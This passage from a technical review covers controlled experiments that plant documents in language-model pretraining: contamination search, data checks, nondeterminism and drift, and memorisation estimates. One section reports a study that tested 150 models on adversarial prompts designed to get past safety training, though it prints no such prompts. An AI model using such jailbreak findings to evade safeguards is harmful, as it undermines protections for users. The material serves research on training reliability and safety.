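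Wei and colleagues searched their corpus with Infini-gram, an index that finds exact strings in very large text collections. For texts of 11 to 40 tokens, they searched for the full text. For a longer text of n tokens, they searched for stretches of n/2 tokens, with a new stretch starting every n/4 tokens. For a 200-token passage, these are tokens 1–100, 51–150 and 101–200. The search finds any copied stretch of at least 149 tokens, because it must contain one of these three. It can miss a stretch of 100 to 148 tokens, depending on where the stretch starts, and it always misses anything shorter.

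They deleted every training document that matched, 7,540 in all, or less than 0.002% of the corpus. They did this before building either stream, so neither the treated nor the control run trained on those documents. Deleting them only from the treated run would have made the deletion part of the treatment. For very short items, such as test questions, a match could be a coincidence, and deleting every match could have removed too much ordinary text. In those cases, they kept the training documents and dropped the items from the experiment.

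They also read the matches by hand and found few false ones. This shows that they deleted little by mistake, but not how many copies they missed. To estimate the number missed, researchers could hide known copies in a sample of the corpus, some with small edits, and count how many the search finds.

AI2 had already trained both the starting checkpoint and the control on the corpus, so Banaei and colleagues could not delete anything from it and could only reject candidate documents. They searched all 13 parts of the pretraining and mid-training data, 8.3 tebibytes of text, for overlaps of at least 40 consecutive words with the candidates, and replaced 156 candidates with new documents. Searching the mid-training data alone would have missed overlaps with the 4 trillion tokens the checkpoint had already trained on.

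For Paloma, Magnusson and colleagues use a search that takes less computation. They store the test paragraphs in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses an exact match but occasionally reports a false one. They then delete any training document that contains a matching paragraph, though a copy that differs by even one character usually goes undetected. They ignore paragraphs of fewer than 13 words or other text units, which often match by coincidence, and don't search code, because it consists largely of short lines that many programs share.

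None of these methods finds paraphrases. If a copy of a press release changes every 30th word, its longest unchanged stretch is 29 words, so a search for 40-word matches would miss it. The methods would also miss a translation or a news story about the same event.

Hidden paraphrases matter more for some questions than for others. If a study measures how well a model retains exact wording, and a coin toss decides which documents go in, held-out documents are as likely to have hidden paraphrases as planted ones. The paraphrases may change the size of the effect but do not favour either group. They are a more serious problem when a study tests whether planting an article taught the model a fact, because the control model may have learned the fact from another source. The treated model would then gain little, and the article would seem less informative than it is.

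Choosing recent or invented material reduces the risk that the inserted text already appears in the corpus. Wei and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia articles about events after their corpus ended, and wrote biographies of fictional people with random identification numbers. Banaei and colleagues used scientific papers and Wikipedia pages that appeared after OLMo 2's data cutoff. New articles can quote older text, so researchers still need to search the corpus for matches.

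### Checks before training

Before training, researchers should freeze a manifest, a file that lists every planted document with its exact tokens, the result of its coin toss and the position of each copy. They then compute the file's hash, a short code that changes if any character in the file changes. If the hash still matches after training, nobody has reassigned documents or altered their text.

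Researchers cannot write a complete manifest in advance if the data depend on how training goes. Every 1,000 steps, Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how well their model knew certain invented facts, then adjusted how often those facts appeared. In such a study, researchers can fix the adjustment rule and the pool of texts before training, but they need to log each insertion as it happens.

Next, the edited files have to match the manifest. Banaei and colleagues compared all 24,081 changed chunks with the saved tokens of the planted documents, which would reveal a missing, truncated or misplaced document. They also compared 20,000 randomly chosen unchanged chunks with AI2's originals. If a packing error, such as a shift, had altered one unchanged chunk in a thousand, the chance of missing it would be 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. But the sample could easily miss isolated errors. If only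 100 chunks in the whole stream were wrong, it would miss them all about 85% of the time.

Hashing every batch shows whether the two streams differ only where intended. Researchers run the data loader for each stream without training a model, compute a hash for each batch and compare the two lists. The batches that differ should be exactly those in the manifest. An unexpected difference means that something has shifted or changed by accident, and a missing one means that a planted document is not reaching its batch. For an experiment like Hubble, where nearly every batch contains planted text, hashing each sequence makes more sense, and about 98% of the hashes should match.

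A file hash can reveal damage during copying or storage, but a file that already had the wrong contents when it was hashed will still pass the check. Banaei and colleagues recorded a hash for each of their 64 data files when they wrote the files, then checked the hashes before training. Wei and colleagues publish a hash for Hubble's token file so that others can check their downloads.

### Checks during training

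Long runs usually stop and restart several times, and each restart could load the wrong file or resume at the wrong place. Banaei and colleagues trained in five stretches. Before each one, they again compared every planted chunk and 5,000 unchanged chunks, and checked the hashes of the settings, the list of planted positions, the software environment and the starting checkpoint. These checks would reveal a file or setting that had changed between stretches.

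They would not reveal a loader that skipped or repeated batches after a restart. To detect this, researchers need a record of what each processor actually read. Banaei and colleagues had kept such records only for the last 5,852 updates, and all 93,632 entries matched the planned order. For the first 18,000 updates, they had to rely on the saved order of the whole run and assume that the loader had resumed correctly. Keeping the full record would have taken little storage and let them check those updates too.

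The number of processors can also affect the data order in some loaders. AI2's loader for OLMo 2 puts the same chunks in each batch however many processors are used, so Banaei and colleagues could use 16 where AI2 had used 256. Wei and colleagues warn that continuing a Hubble run in GPT-NeoX is tricky on hardware that doesn't match theirs. Comparing batch hashes right after a restart shows whether the order has stayed the same.

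A planted document can be in the right batch and still have no effect on the model. AI2's training code ignores the loss on any chunk in which a short string of tokens repeats at least 32 times in a row. This filter excluded 43 planted chunks, including the only chunk of each of two documents that the researchers planted just once. The model learned nothing from those two documents, although the data files were correct. Researchers can catch this before training by applying the filter to the planted documents and counting how many tokens of each contribute to the loss.

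The broadest check is to compare the training losses of the two runs. If computation is deterministic, so that repeating it gives exactly the same numbers, the losses should be identical up to and including the last batch before the first planted document. The point at which they first differ helps to locate the fault:

- If they differ at the first update, the starting weights or the first batch do not match. The program computes this loss before it changes any weights, so the optimiser cannot be the cause.
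- If they match at first and separate soon afterwards, while the batch hashes still agree, the likely causes are the optimiser's saved state, the learning rate or another training setting.
- If they still match after the first changed batch, the planted text is not reaching the model, perhaps because the loader is reading the original files.

This check can catch faults that a comparison of settings files would miss. AI2's settings for OLMo 2 give a penalty term in the loss a weight of 10⁻⁵, but the version of the code that Banaei and colleagues used ignores that value and applies 10⁻⁴. Two runs with the same settings file but different versions of the code could therefore train with different penalty weights.

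The comparison works only if the runs share some training before the first planted document. Hubble's 100-billion-token runs share almost none. In the OLMo 2 study, the first planted chunk arrived at update 240, after 239 updates on identical data, but the losses could not match exactly because the two runs used different numbers of processors and different computational routines. The losses should still rise and fall together from batch to batch, because both models are training on the same easy and difficult text. If they stop doing so after a restart, the data streams probably no longer match.

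## What matched seeds hold fixed and what they do not

Banaei and colleagues started from AI2's checkpoint and trained in AI2's data order, but they could not reproduce AI2's losses exactly. A seed fixes a training program's random choices but not its arithmetic. Tiny numerical differences grow during training until two full runs with the same seed end up almost as far apart as two runs with different seeds. Planted text also introduces differences that grow this way, even on machines that repeat every calculation exactly. Matching the seeds therefore makes a pair easier to check, but it removes less chance variation than researchers might expect.

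### What a seed determines

A seed determines a fixed sequence of random numbers, which training uses to set the initial weights and the data order. If a recipe uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each update, the seed also determines which parts. DataDecide uses a single seed for both the initial weights and the data order.

Even these choices can depend on the machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that the same seed produces different random sequences on a conventional processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. (GPUs are the highly parallel processors on which most language models train.) On a single Nvidia GPU, the numbers can also depend on how the program divides its work. They solved this with a generator that computes the i-th random number directly from the seed and i, so every device produces the same sequence. A simpler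 precaution is to save the initial weights and the data order once, then load the same files in both runs.

### Why the same calculation gives different results

Computers store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every operation. The order in which they add numbers therefore affects the total. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in single precision, a format that keeps about seven significant digits:

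(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

In the first line, the computer rounds 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ back to 10⁸ and the small number disappears.

A GPU is fast because it splits a long sum among many units and then combines their partial results. The order in which it combines them is hardest to control in the backward pass of attention. Attention is the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, and the backward pass is the stage of training that computes the gradients. Hundreds of units each calculate part of the same gradient. In the fastest version, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it is ready, in an order that varies from run to run.

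The choice of kernel can also change the result. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and different kernels for the same operation may split its sums differently. Hardware instructions can also differ in how they round a calculation such as a × b + c. Some round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The compiler selects the instructions for each device, so a new device or software version can change the result.

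Large runs add another source of variation. Each GPU computes gradients for its share of the batch, and the GPUs then add their results together. The order of addition depends on the number of GPUs and the route their partial sums take. Banaei and colleagues kept the contents of every batch the same, but they used 16 processors where AI2 had used 256, which changed the order of these sums.

### Deterministic training and its cost

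Deterministic training guarantees identical results only on the same machine with the same software. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from reproducibility, which they define as getting the same results on different hardware. PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, has a deterministic mode that replaces nondeterministic operations with deterministic ones and stops with an error if it has no replacement. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the guarantee covers only one PyTorch release on one platform. A treated run on new hardware may therefore differ from an older control run even if both used this mode.

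Most of the slowdown from deterministic training comes from attention, because units that could have added their results at once must add them in turn. Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a common implementation of attention, processed up to 37.9% less data per second than the standard one. They made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast by changing the order in which the units work. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 25% for FlashAttention-4, the successor to FlashAttention-3. Qiang and colleagues consider the slowdown from making the other main operations deterministic small in typical language-model training.

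The whole training run slows by less than these percentages. A 37.9% drop in speed makes the backward pass of attention take about 1.6 times as long. If that pass normally accounts for a fifth of the training time, the whole run takes about 12% longer. Some developers already accept the slowdown. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic training with minimal overhead, and Kim, Kotha and colleagues ran most of the experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) deterministically on TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning.

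Getting identical results on different hardware slows training far more. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens in a way that lets anyone repeat any training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers. Their cluster of 48 GPUs processed about 169,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.14 million for optimised standard software, so training took nearly seven times as long. Part of the slowdown came from hashing the model's state at every step, without which the cluster processed about 217,000 tokens per second. The researchers trained in a low-precision 8-bit format to save time. On a single eight-GPU machine, their reproducible code was about 12 times slower than standard software when both used the more usual 16-bit format.

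In principle, researchers could branch from one of Open-1B's checkpoints on their own hardware and use the released run as a control that matches exactly until the first planted document. For most pairs, determinism on one cluster is enough. It lets researchers confirm, as Speck and Shepard did, that paired runs have identical weights just before the planted passage.

### How small differences grow

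Each update depends on the current weights, so if one weight differs slightly between two runs, their next gradients also differ slightly. The update then changes many other weights by different amounts in each run, and the following update starts from these larger differences.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested how small a difference could make two training runs diverge. They trained an image classifier deterministically, then trained it again after changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training images and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%, but the models still differed. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with many different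 weights, these changes produced roughly as much variation between models as new initial weights did.

The researchers also varied one source of randomness at a time, training 100 models for each. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 points when they changed the initial weights, 0.25 when they changed the data order, and 0.22 when they left only the GPU arithmetic uncontrolled. In every group, two models typically disagreed on more than 10% of the test images. The pattern was the same for a small language model, with 17.3% disagreement whether they varied the initial weights or the random operations during training.

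These were small models, but large language models also diverge. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started three runs of a one-billion-parameter DataDecide model with the same weights, data order, code and settings, but did not control GPU arithmetic. After a single update, at least 93 of the model's 99 weight arrays differed between any two runs. The distance between the full sets of weights was only 2.5 millionths of their overall size, but it grew by a factor of nearly 8,000, to about 2%, by update 100. Running on a different machine of the same type made almost no difference.

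Chang and colleagues also repeated the whole 69,369-step run twice. To measure how far apart two sets of weights w and w′ were, they used the relative distance

‖w − w′‖ / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If two sets have the same overall size and point in unrelated directions, this distance is √2, or about 1.41. Released DataDecide models with different seeds ended 1.42 apart. The first rerun ended 1.34 from the original model despite having the same seed, so it was 94% as far away as a model with a different one. Most of the drift happened early. By step 2,500, the rerun was already 86% as far from the original as two models with different seeds were from each other.

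The models still performed about equally well. After step 10,000, the loss of both reruns on held-out text stayed within 0.011 of the average for the three released models with different seeds, which differed from that average by up to 0.008. Two models with similar loss curves, such as OLMo-2-1B and the version that Bordt and Pawelczyk trained with planted text, may therefore behave differently in detail.

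### Planted text also makes runs drift

A planted document changes its batch's gradient by much more than rounding error does. Even with deterministic training, the two runs of a pair therefore start to diverge at the first planted document, and some of the eventual difference between them is unrelated to what the document is about.

Suppose researchers plant the forum posts whose writers apologise a lot, and could repeat the treated run with many trivially different versions of the posts. One version might have an extra comma and another might have two posts in the opposite order. Write τ(s, v) for the effect on the model's apology rate with seed s and version v. It has two parts:

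τ(s, v) = τ̄(s) + δ(s, v).

Here τ̄(s) is the average effect over all versions, which reflects the posts' content, and δ(s, v) is the drift caused by one exact version. An experiment with a single pair measures only their sum. A treated model that apologises in 12% of its answers might have apologised in 11% or 13% if trained with the extra comma.

Under deterministic training, repeating the pair without changing anything gives exactly the same drift. Researchers might mistake this repeatability for precision. To learn how large the drift is, they have to change something that shouldn't matter.

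Early in training, planting fewer documents may do little to reduce the drift, since a change to one weight can be enough to start it. But the effect of the content often shrinks as the number of documents falls, so a small set planted near the start may affect general behaviour much less than the drift does.

Drift is less of a problem for measuring retention if researchers choose which documents to plant by coin toss. Drift can make some documents easier to predict and others harder, but it does not systematically favour the planted ones.

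Matching seeds ensures that both models train on almost the same text and lets researchers compare the data streams batch by batch. But it makes the estimated effect more precise only if the two runs' chance deviations remain correlated, and evidence from repeated runs suggests that this correlation can be weak.

### Refusals in 150 models

The most direct evidence comes from Chang and colleagues' main experiment, which tested whether two language models with the same pretraining data and the same safety training would refuse the same harmful requests. They took one-billion-parameter models from all 25 DataDecide recipes, where a recipe is a particular choice and filtering of pretraining data. Each recipe had three pretraining runs with different seeds, giving 75 models. They then gave each model the same post-training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, which produced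 150 models.

The researchers tested each model on 3,212 adversarial prompts, which make harmful requests in ways intended to get past a model's safety training. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, and a classifier labelled the refusals. They then calculated the share of answers to each prompt that were not refusals, and correlated these shares between pairs of models. A correlation near 1 means the same prompts tended to get past both models.

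Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a model's refusal rate, so even a model's correlation with itself would be below 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues divided each correlation r by √(ρₐρ_b), where ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' measurements. They estimated each reliability by comparing the model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones.

| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation |
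|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same recipe and pretraining seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only 0.032 more. The same order held in all 25 recipes. Using refusals alone, the researchers could match each model to its partner from the same pretraining run in all 75 cases.

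The same-seed figure comes from the two complete reruns described above, which used one recipe. For that recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models with different seeds and 0.985 between models from the same pretraining run. Sharing a seed closed only about 18% of the gap between those two values. This benefit may not be general, since on harmless prompts same-seed pairs agreed slightly less than different-seed pairs (0.819 versus 0.851).

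A DataDecide seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, and Chang and colleagues also tested these separately. They trained one model with the initial weights of the first released run and the data order of the second, and another with the reverse combination. The correlation was 0.823 for pairs that shared neither, and 0.822 both for pairs that shared only the initial weights and for pairs that shared only the data order. The 95% interval for each change in correlation ran from −0.008 to 0.006, so any benefit was probably small. These intervals account for variation in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of pretraining runs.

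Kim and colleagues found something similar by averaging the predictions of several models, which improves performance mainly when the models make different mistakes. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the improvement they got from changing both. Researchers therefore shouldn't expect two models to behave alike just because they share the same initial weights or the same data order.

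### How often a model refuses

A paired experiment is more likely to compare overall refusal rates than particular prompts, and the data recipe matters more for overall rates. The recipe explained an estimated 49% of the variation between the 150 models in how often the adversarial prompts succeeded, the pretraining run 32%, and the post-training seed 19%. These shares are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

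A single model's average non-refusal rate was still an imprecise estimate of its recipe's typical rate, with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. With three pretraining runs, each post-trained once, the standard error fell to 1.99 points, as expected from 3.44/√3. The average rates of the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so the error from using one model was about as large as the differences between entire training corpora.

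Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes using one model from each. In 23.4% of cases, the resulting order was the reverse of the order given by the full six-model averages. Those averages included the two models being compared, which makes agreement more likely, so the reversal rate against an independent set of models would probably be higher.

For a difference between one treated and one control model, the standard error would be

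3.44 × √2 ≈ 4.9 percentage points

if their chance deviations were independent. A five-point difference in refusals would then be unremarkable. The researchers didn't measure how much a shared seed reduces this error, but the low agreement between same-seed reruns gives little reason to expect a large reduction.

All the main results come from one-billion-parameter DataDecide models. For one recipe, the researchers also tested models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and the gap between sharing and not sharing a pretraining run was slightly larger at those sizes. Larger models might behave differently. The post-training methods were also similar throughout, although replacing the safety data left the gap almost unchanged.

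Another limitation is that the refusal classifier often missed refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, while a check against human labels suggested about 27.8%. The standard errors above are based on the classifier's labels, so they may not apply to rates based on human labels. Human labels on four models also showed more agreement between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs, but the gap was smaller than with the classifier's labels. Other outcomes, such as political opinions or mathematical ability, may vary more or less between runs.

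### Whether late branches stay closer

Two branches from a shared checkpoint have less time to drift apart than two full runs, and they start from a network that may be less sensitive to small changes. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Frankle and colleagues (2020), who trained two copies of a network from the same checkpoint with different random batches. Copies that separated early in training ended up in different regions of low loss, while those that separated later stayed in the same region.

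To test whether two networks are in the same region, researchers gradually mix their weights and measure the loss along the way. For networks A and B, the loss barrier is the largest value of

loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − [α × loss(A) + (1 − α) × loss(B)]

as α goes from 0 to 1. With no barrier, the mixtures do about as well as the two networks themselves. This is linear mode connectivity.

Kwok and colleagues made the test more precise by removing all other randomness. They copied an image classifier at different points in training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on the same batches. At the start of training, changing one weight was enough to produce a barrier. A change of the same size had much less effect 0.5% of the way through. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the network's initial weights to produce any barrier.

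Summers and Dinneen found that stability improved more slowly when they varied the randomness from a chosen point onwards. Starting after 50 of the 500 passes through the data left almost as much variation in accuracy as starting at once, and the variation declined only gradually with later starts. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen added fresh randomness throughout the rest of training, while Kwok and colleagues made a single change. Models without a barrier between them can also give different answers to individual questions. Planting text in many batches is closer to repeated disturbance, so the rapid gain in stability after a single change may overestimate how stable such runs are.

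Kwok and colleagues trained OLMo language models further on mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints at different points in pretraining. In some cases, the models with more pretraining were more sensitive to small changes. A late branch that continues on ordinary pretraining text may therefore be more stable than one that switches to specialised data.

In the 150-model study, models that shared all their pretraining and differed only in the order of their post-training examples had nearly identical patterns of refusal, with a correlation of 0.984. This is encouraging for late branches, but post-training is a different process, so the result doesn't establish how close two late pretraining branches would stay. When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated short, early stretches of OLMo 2's training, the repeats differed noticeably despite the shared checkpoint. Researchers who use branches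 still have to measure the drift at the checkpoint they have chosen.

### Using a null pair

A null pair is two runs of the same condition. Comparing them shows how much two models can differ when the researchers change nothing they care about. If training is nondeterministic, the researchers can run the control twice. If training is deterministic, a second control would be identical to the first, so they need to make a harmless change, such as replacing a few ordinary sequences with others from the same sources at the step where the planted text first appears in the treated run.

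A null pair should resemble the treated pair in everything except the documents. Its runs should separate at the same point in training, continue for the same length of time, and involve the same change of hardware, if there is one. Banaei and colleagues could form a suitable null pair from AI2's run and a repeat of it on their own processors, without any planted text.

Researchers can also estimate drift by comparing released models trained with different seeds, which takes less compute than training new ones. This should give a rough estimate for experiments that start from random weights, because same-seed reruns agreed only slightly more than different-seed runs on adversarial prompts. It would probably overestimate the drift between runs that branch from a late checkpoint.

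Researchers can use one null pair to spot a possible false result. Suppose the control model apologises in 10% of its answers, the treated model in 12%, and a second control in 11.8%. The two controls differ by almost as much as the treated model and the first control, so the researchers have no reason to attribute the extra apologies to the forum posts.

A small null difference is much less informative, because two models can have similar rates by chance. Suppose the second control apologises in 10.4% of its answers, so the null difference is 0.4 percentage points. If such differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.2 to 13 points. With only two controls to estimate the variation, the treated model's difference from their average would have to be 11 times the null difference to be significant at the 5% level, assuming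 all three runs vary independently and by similar amounts. The controls average 10.2%, so the treated model would need an apology rate of at least 14.6%, and its rate is only 12%.

A single null pair is more useful for measurements on individual documents. If researchers score thousands of documents under both control models, the spread of the differences shows how much drift alone changes a document's log-likelihood. A planted document's gain must be large relative to that spread before researchers can attribute it to planting.

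## Estimating the effect of a single planted document

A planted document's gain combines the effect of training on that document, the effect of the other planted documents, and random drift between the two runs. To isolate the document's own effect, researchers have trained hundreds of models on random selections of the data, followed one existing run from checkpoint to checkpoint, or trained a single pair and randomly decided whether to insert each document. Only the first method gives a usable estimate for each document. The other two need less compute but estimate an average over many documents, which is enough for most questions about retention.

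### Training hundreds of models on random subsets

The most direct approach is to train many models with a document and many without it, then compare the averages. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, explained why this is impractical for a whole dataset. They measured how much more often an image classifier labels each training image correctly if that image was in its training data. Removing one image at a time and retraining takes about 100 runs per image for a standard error of 0.1, or 5 million runs for a dataset of 50,000 images.

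They avoided this by training each model on a random 70% of the data. Every image is in some subsets and missing from others, so the same models can be used to estimate the effect of every image. They trained 2,000 models for one large dataset and 4,000 for each of two smaller ones. By their error bound, the estimate for each image has a typical error of at most 0.035 with 4,000 models, however many images there are.

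Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to text. They define the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as

mem(x) = E[M(S, x) | x in S] − E[M(S, x) | x not in S].

Here S is a random subset of the training data, M(S, x) is the performance on x of a model trained on S (measured as the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly), and E is the average over subsets and seeds. The experiments used about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news articles, web pages and Wikipedia). For each collection, 400 models with 112 million parameters were each trained on a random quarter of the documents.

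Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. If a document's score varies between models with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of mem(x) is

s × √(1/100 + 1/300) ≈ 0.12s.

A single pair of models gives an error of 1.41s, about 12 times that of the 400 models. Matching their precision with separate pairs would take 150 pairs for every document, while the 400 models cover two million documents at once. Fewer models might have been enough to rank the documents, because rankings from separate groups of 96 models agreed closely.

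Unusual text, such as passages in capital letters, tables and documents in several languages, had the highest scores. One news report in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens with accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models that weren't. Notices about stock options that a website had generated from a template scored about 0.04, because models could learn the template from the other notices. Scores were also low for very easy documents, which models predicted well without training on them, and for very hard ones, which models failed to learn even with training. The models went through their data 60 times, so one pass of ordinary pretraining would leave much smaller effects.

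The notices illustrate a limitation of the measure. If a document has many near-copies, the models that did not train on it have usually trained on some of those copies, so the difference between the two groups shrinks. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-copy, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-copies and counterfactual memorisation.

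A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model cannot reproduce the text. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. For some questions, they added four versions of the answer, each with one token changed. Including a unique question and answer lowered the model's loss on it by 1.41 on average, while including one with near-copies lowered it by only 0.50. Yet on a standard measure of text overlap, the models' answers were about five times as similar to the originals for questions with near-copies as for unique ones. Counterfactual memorisation measures whether removing one document would make a difference, so a publisher who wants to know whether a model can recite a widely copied article has to test that directly.

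### Following one run from checkpoint to checkpoint

The comparison that Lesci and colleagues make between training and validation texts needs no new training at all, only a released run with its checkpoints and data order. They use difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares how much two groups change over time. For sequences on which the model trained at step g, the estimated effect at a later checkpoint c is

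[Y(c, trained) − Y(g−1, trained)] − [Y(c, validation) − Y(g−1, validation)],

where Y is the average log-likelihood of a group and g−1 is the last checkpoint before the model reached the sequences.

Suppose the averages per token are as follows:

| | Before step g | After step g | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences trained on at step g | −2.60 | −2.48 | +0.12 |
| Validation sequences | −2.55 | −2.47 | +0.08 |

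The estimate is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 nats per token. The sequences happened to be harder to predict from the start, so comparing the groups only after step g would give −0.01, as if training had made them harder.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the sequences, the model would have improved by the same average amount on both groups. This is a weaker requirement than equal difficulty, and it holds if the training sequences were chosen at random. It can fail if researchers choose the documents deliberately, as with a study of legal contracts. If the model is improving quickly at legal text, it will improve more on the contracts than on a mixed validation set, even without training on them directly. Held-out contracts would make a better comparison group. If the training data is randomly ordered, contracts the model hasn't yet trained on could also serve until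 it trains on them.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, whose checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. They therefore treated all the training sequences between two checkpoints as one group and sampled about 100 from each group, for a total of 14,300, plus 2,000 validation sequences. Training on a sequence raised its likelihood most when the learning rate was high. Much of this effect later faded. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups had no detectable effect left, and the most recent groups had the largest. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting effect, and larger models retained more. Biderman and colleagues had found no link between a text's position in training and its memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the two studies used different measures and statistical methods.

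These estimates are averages over a group of sequences. The run doesn't show how likely an individual sequence would have been if the model hadn't trained on it, because the validation average can be far from that likelihood.

### One pair with documents assigned by coin toss

One pair of models can also provide an estimate of counterfactual memorisation. *TRAP* (2026) points out that if a document is randomly assigned to one of two similarly trained models, the difference between the models is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the document's effect. Averaging over thousands of documents removes most of that noise.

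Banaei and colleagues did this when they reran the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2's one-billion-parameter model, using AI2's seed-42 run as the control. To form the 7,814 pairs, they sorted documents by source, length and difficulty, measuring difficulty by how well the starting checkpoint predicted the text. They then paired neighbouring documents and tossed a coin for each pair.

For N pairs, the estimated effect is the average difference in gain within a pair:

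τ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [gain(planted document) − gain(held-out partner)].

The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and the planted one appeared once. They consist of 2,232 pairs of arXiv papers (some shortened), 1,600 pairs of Wikipedia pages, and 1,000 pairs of Stack Exchange posts.

The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token, with a 95% interval from 0.0212 to 0.0229, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. The planted document had the higher gain in 85.4% of pairs. Because of the coin tosses, each pair would have been equally likely to give a difference of the opposite sign if planting made no difference. Banaei and colleagues therefore tested the result by reversing the signs at random 100,000 times and recalculating the average each time. None of the recalculated averages was as large as the real one, which was 40 standard deviations from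 zero on this test.

The coin toss makes the comparison fair only if both documents have the same format. In a separate set of 278 pairs, the researchers planted papers converted from their LaTeX source files but scored the held-out partners as text extracted from PDFs. The control had trained on neither version, so its scores should not have separated the two groups, but they did so easily because the formats differed. Researchers can check any pair for this problem by scoring all the documents under the control alone and confirming that planted and held-out documents get similar scores.

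When Banaei and colleagues scored both papers in the same format, the control's scores for the two no longer differed clearly. Planting the LaTeX version also raised the likelihood of the PDF version, but only about a third as much (0.35, 95% interval 0.10 to 0.53). A study that plants one version of a text and tests another may therefore greatly underestimate how much the model retained.

### Spillover to papers that nobody planted

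Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token on average, although neither model had trained on them. Planting a paper added only 0.0232 on top of this. A planted paper's total gain was therefore about

0.0421 + 0.0232 = 0.0653.

Comparing the two models only on the planted papers would give an effect of 0.0653, an overestimate by a factor of 2.8. Across all 4,832 pairs, where held-out documents gained 0.0243 on average, the same mistake would roughly double the estimate.

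The most likely reason is that the planted papers made the treated model better at scientific papers in general. Papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million planted tokens, and arXiv papers had the largest spillover. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and Stack Exchange posts 0.0066. The amount of planted text doesn't explain all the differences, since edited Wikipedia pages received more planted tokens than ordinary ones but gained less. Some of the shift may also come from the two runs using different hardware and computational routines, and a null pair would show how much.

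Single documents rarely have visible effects of this kind. Zhang and colleagues used their 400 models to estimate how much each training document changed performance on validation texts. For most validation texts, any one document had almost no effect. The strongest influences were between nearly identical texts, such as two copies of a news report from different web addresses. In the OLMo 2 study, researchers inserted thousands of papers on varied subjects together, so many small influences could add up.

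Subtracting the held-out partner's gain removes the shared part of the spillover on average, but the two partners do not benefit equally. For example, a paper on galaxy formation gains more from other astronomy papers than a paper on graph theory does. This unevenness remains after the subtraction and makes individual estimates noisy. The estimate of 0.0221 describes the effect of planting a document alongside thousands of others, and a paper planted alone in the same run might have a somewhat different effect.

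### Why one document is hard to identify

A publisher may want to know whether a model was trained on a particular article. Banaei and colleagues tested how well they could determine this from the gain, counting a higher gain as evidence that a document was in the training data. They call the planted documents members and the held-out ones non-members.

They measured performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Scoring documents by gain gave an AUC of 0.767. This is lower than the 85.4% success rate within pairs because a random comparison can compare a planted forum post with a held-out scientific paper that benefited from spillover.

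Claiming that a particular document was in the training data requires a low false-positive rate. At a threshold that flags 1% of non-members, the gain identifies only 3.8% of members, or about 186 of the 4,832. The planted documents' scores are higher on average, but they overlap almost entirely with those of the held-out documents. The difference within a pair averages 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309.

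Even these few detections are hard to use if members are rare. If 200 of 100,000 documents were members, the threshold would flag about 8 of them and nearly 1,000 of the 99,800 non-members, so fewer than one in 100 flagged documents would have been in the training data. If half the documents were members, 79% of the flags would be correct.

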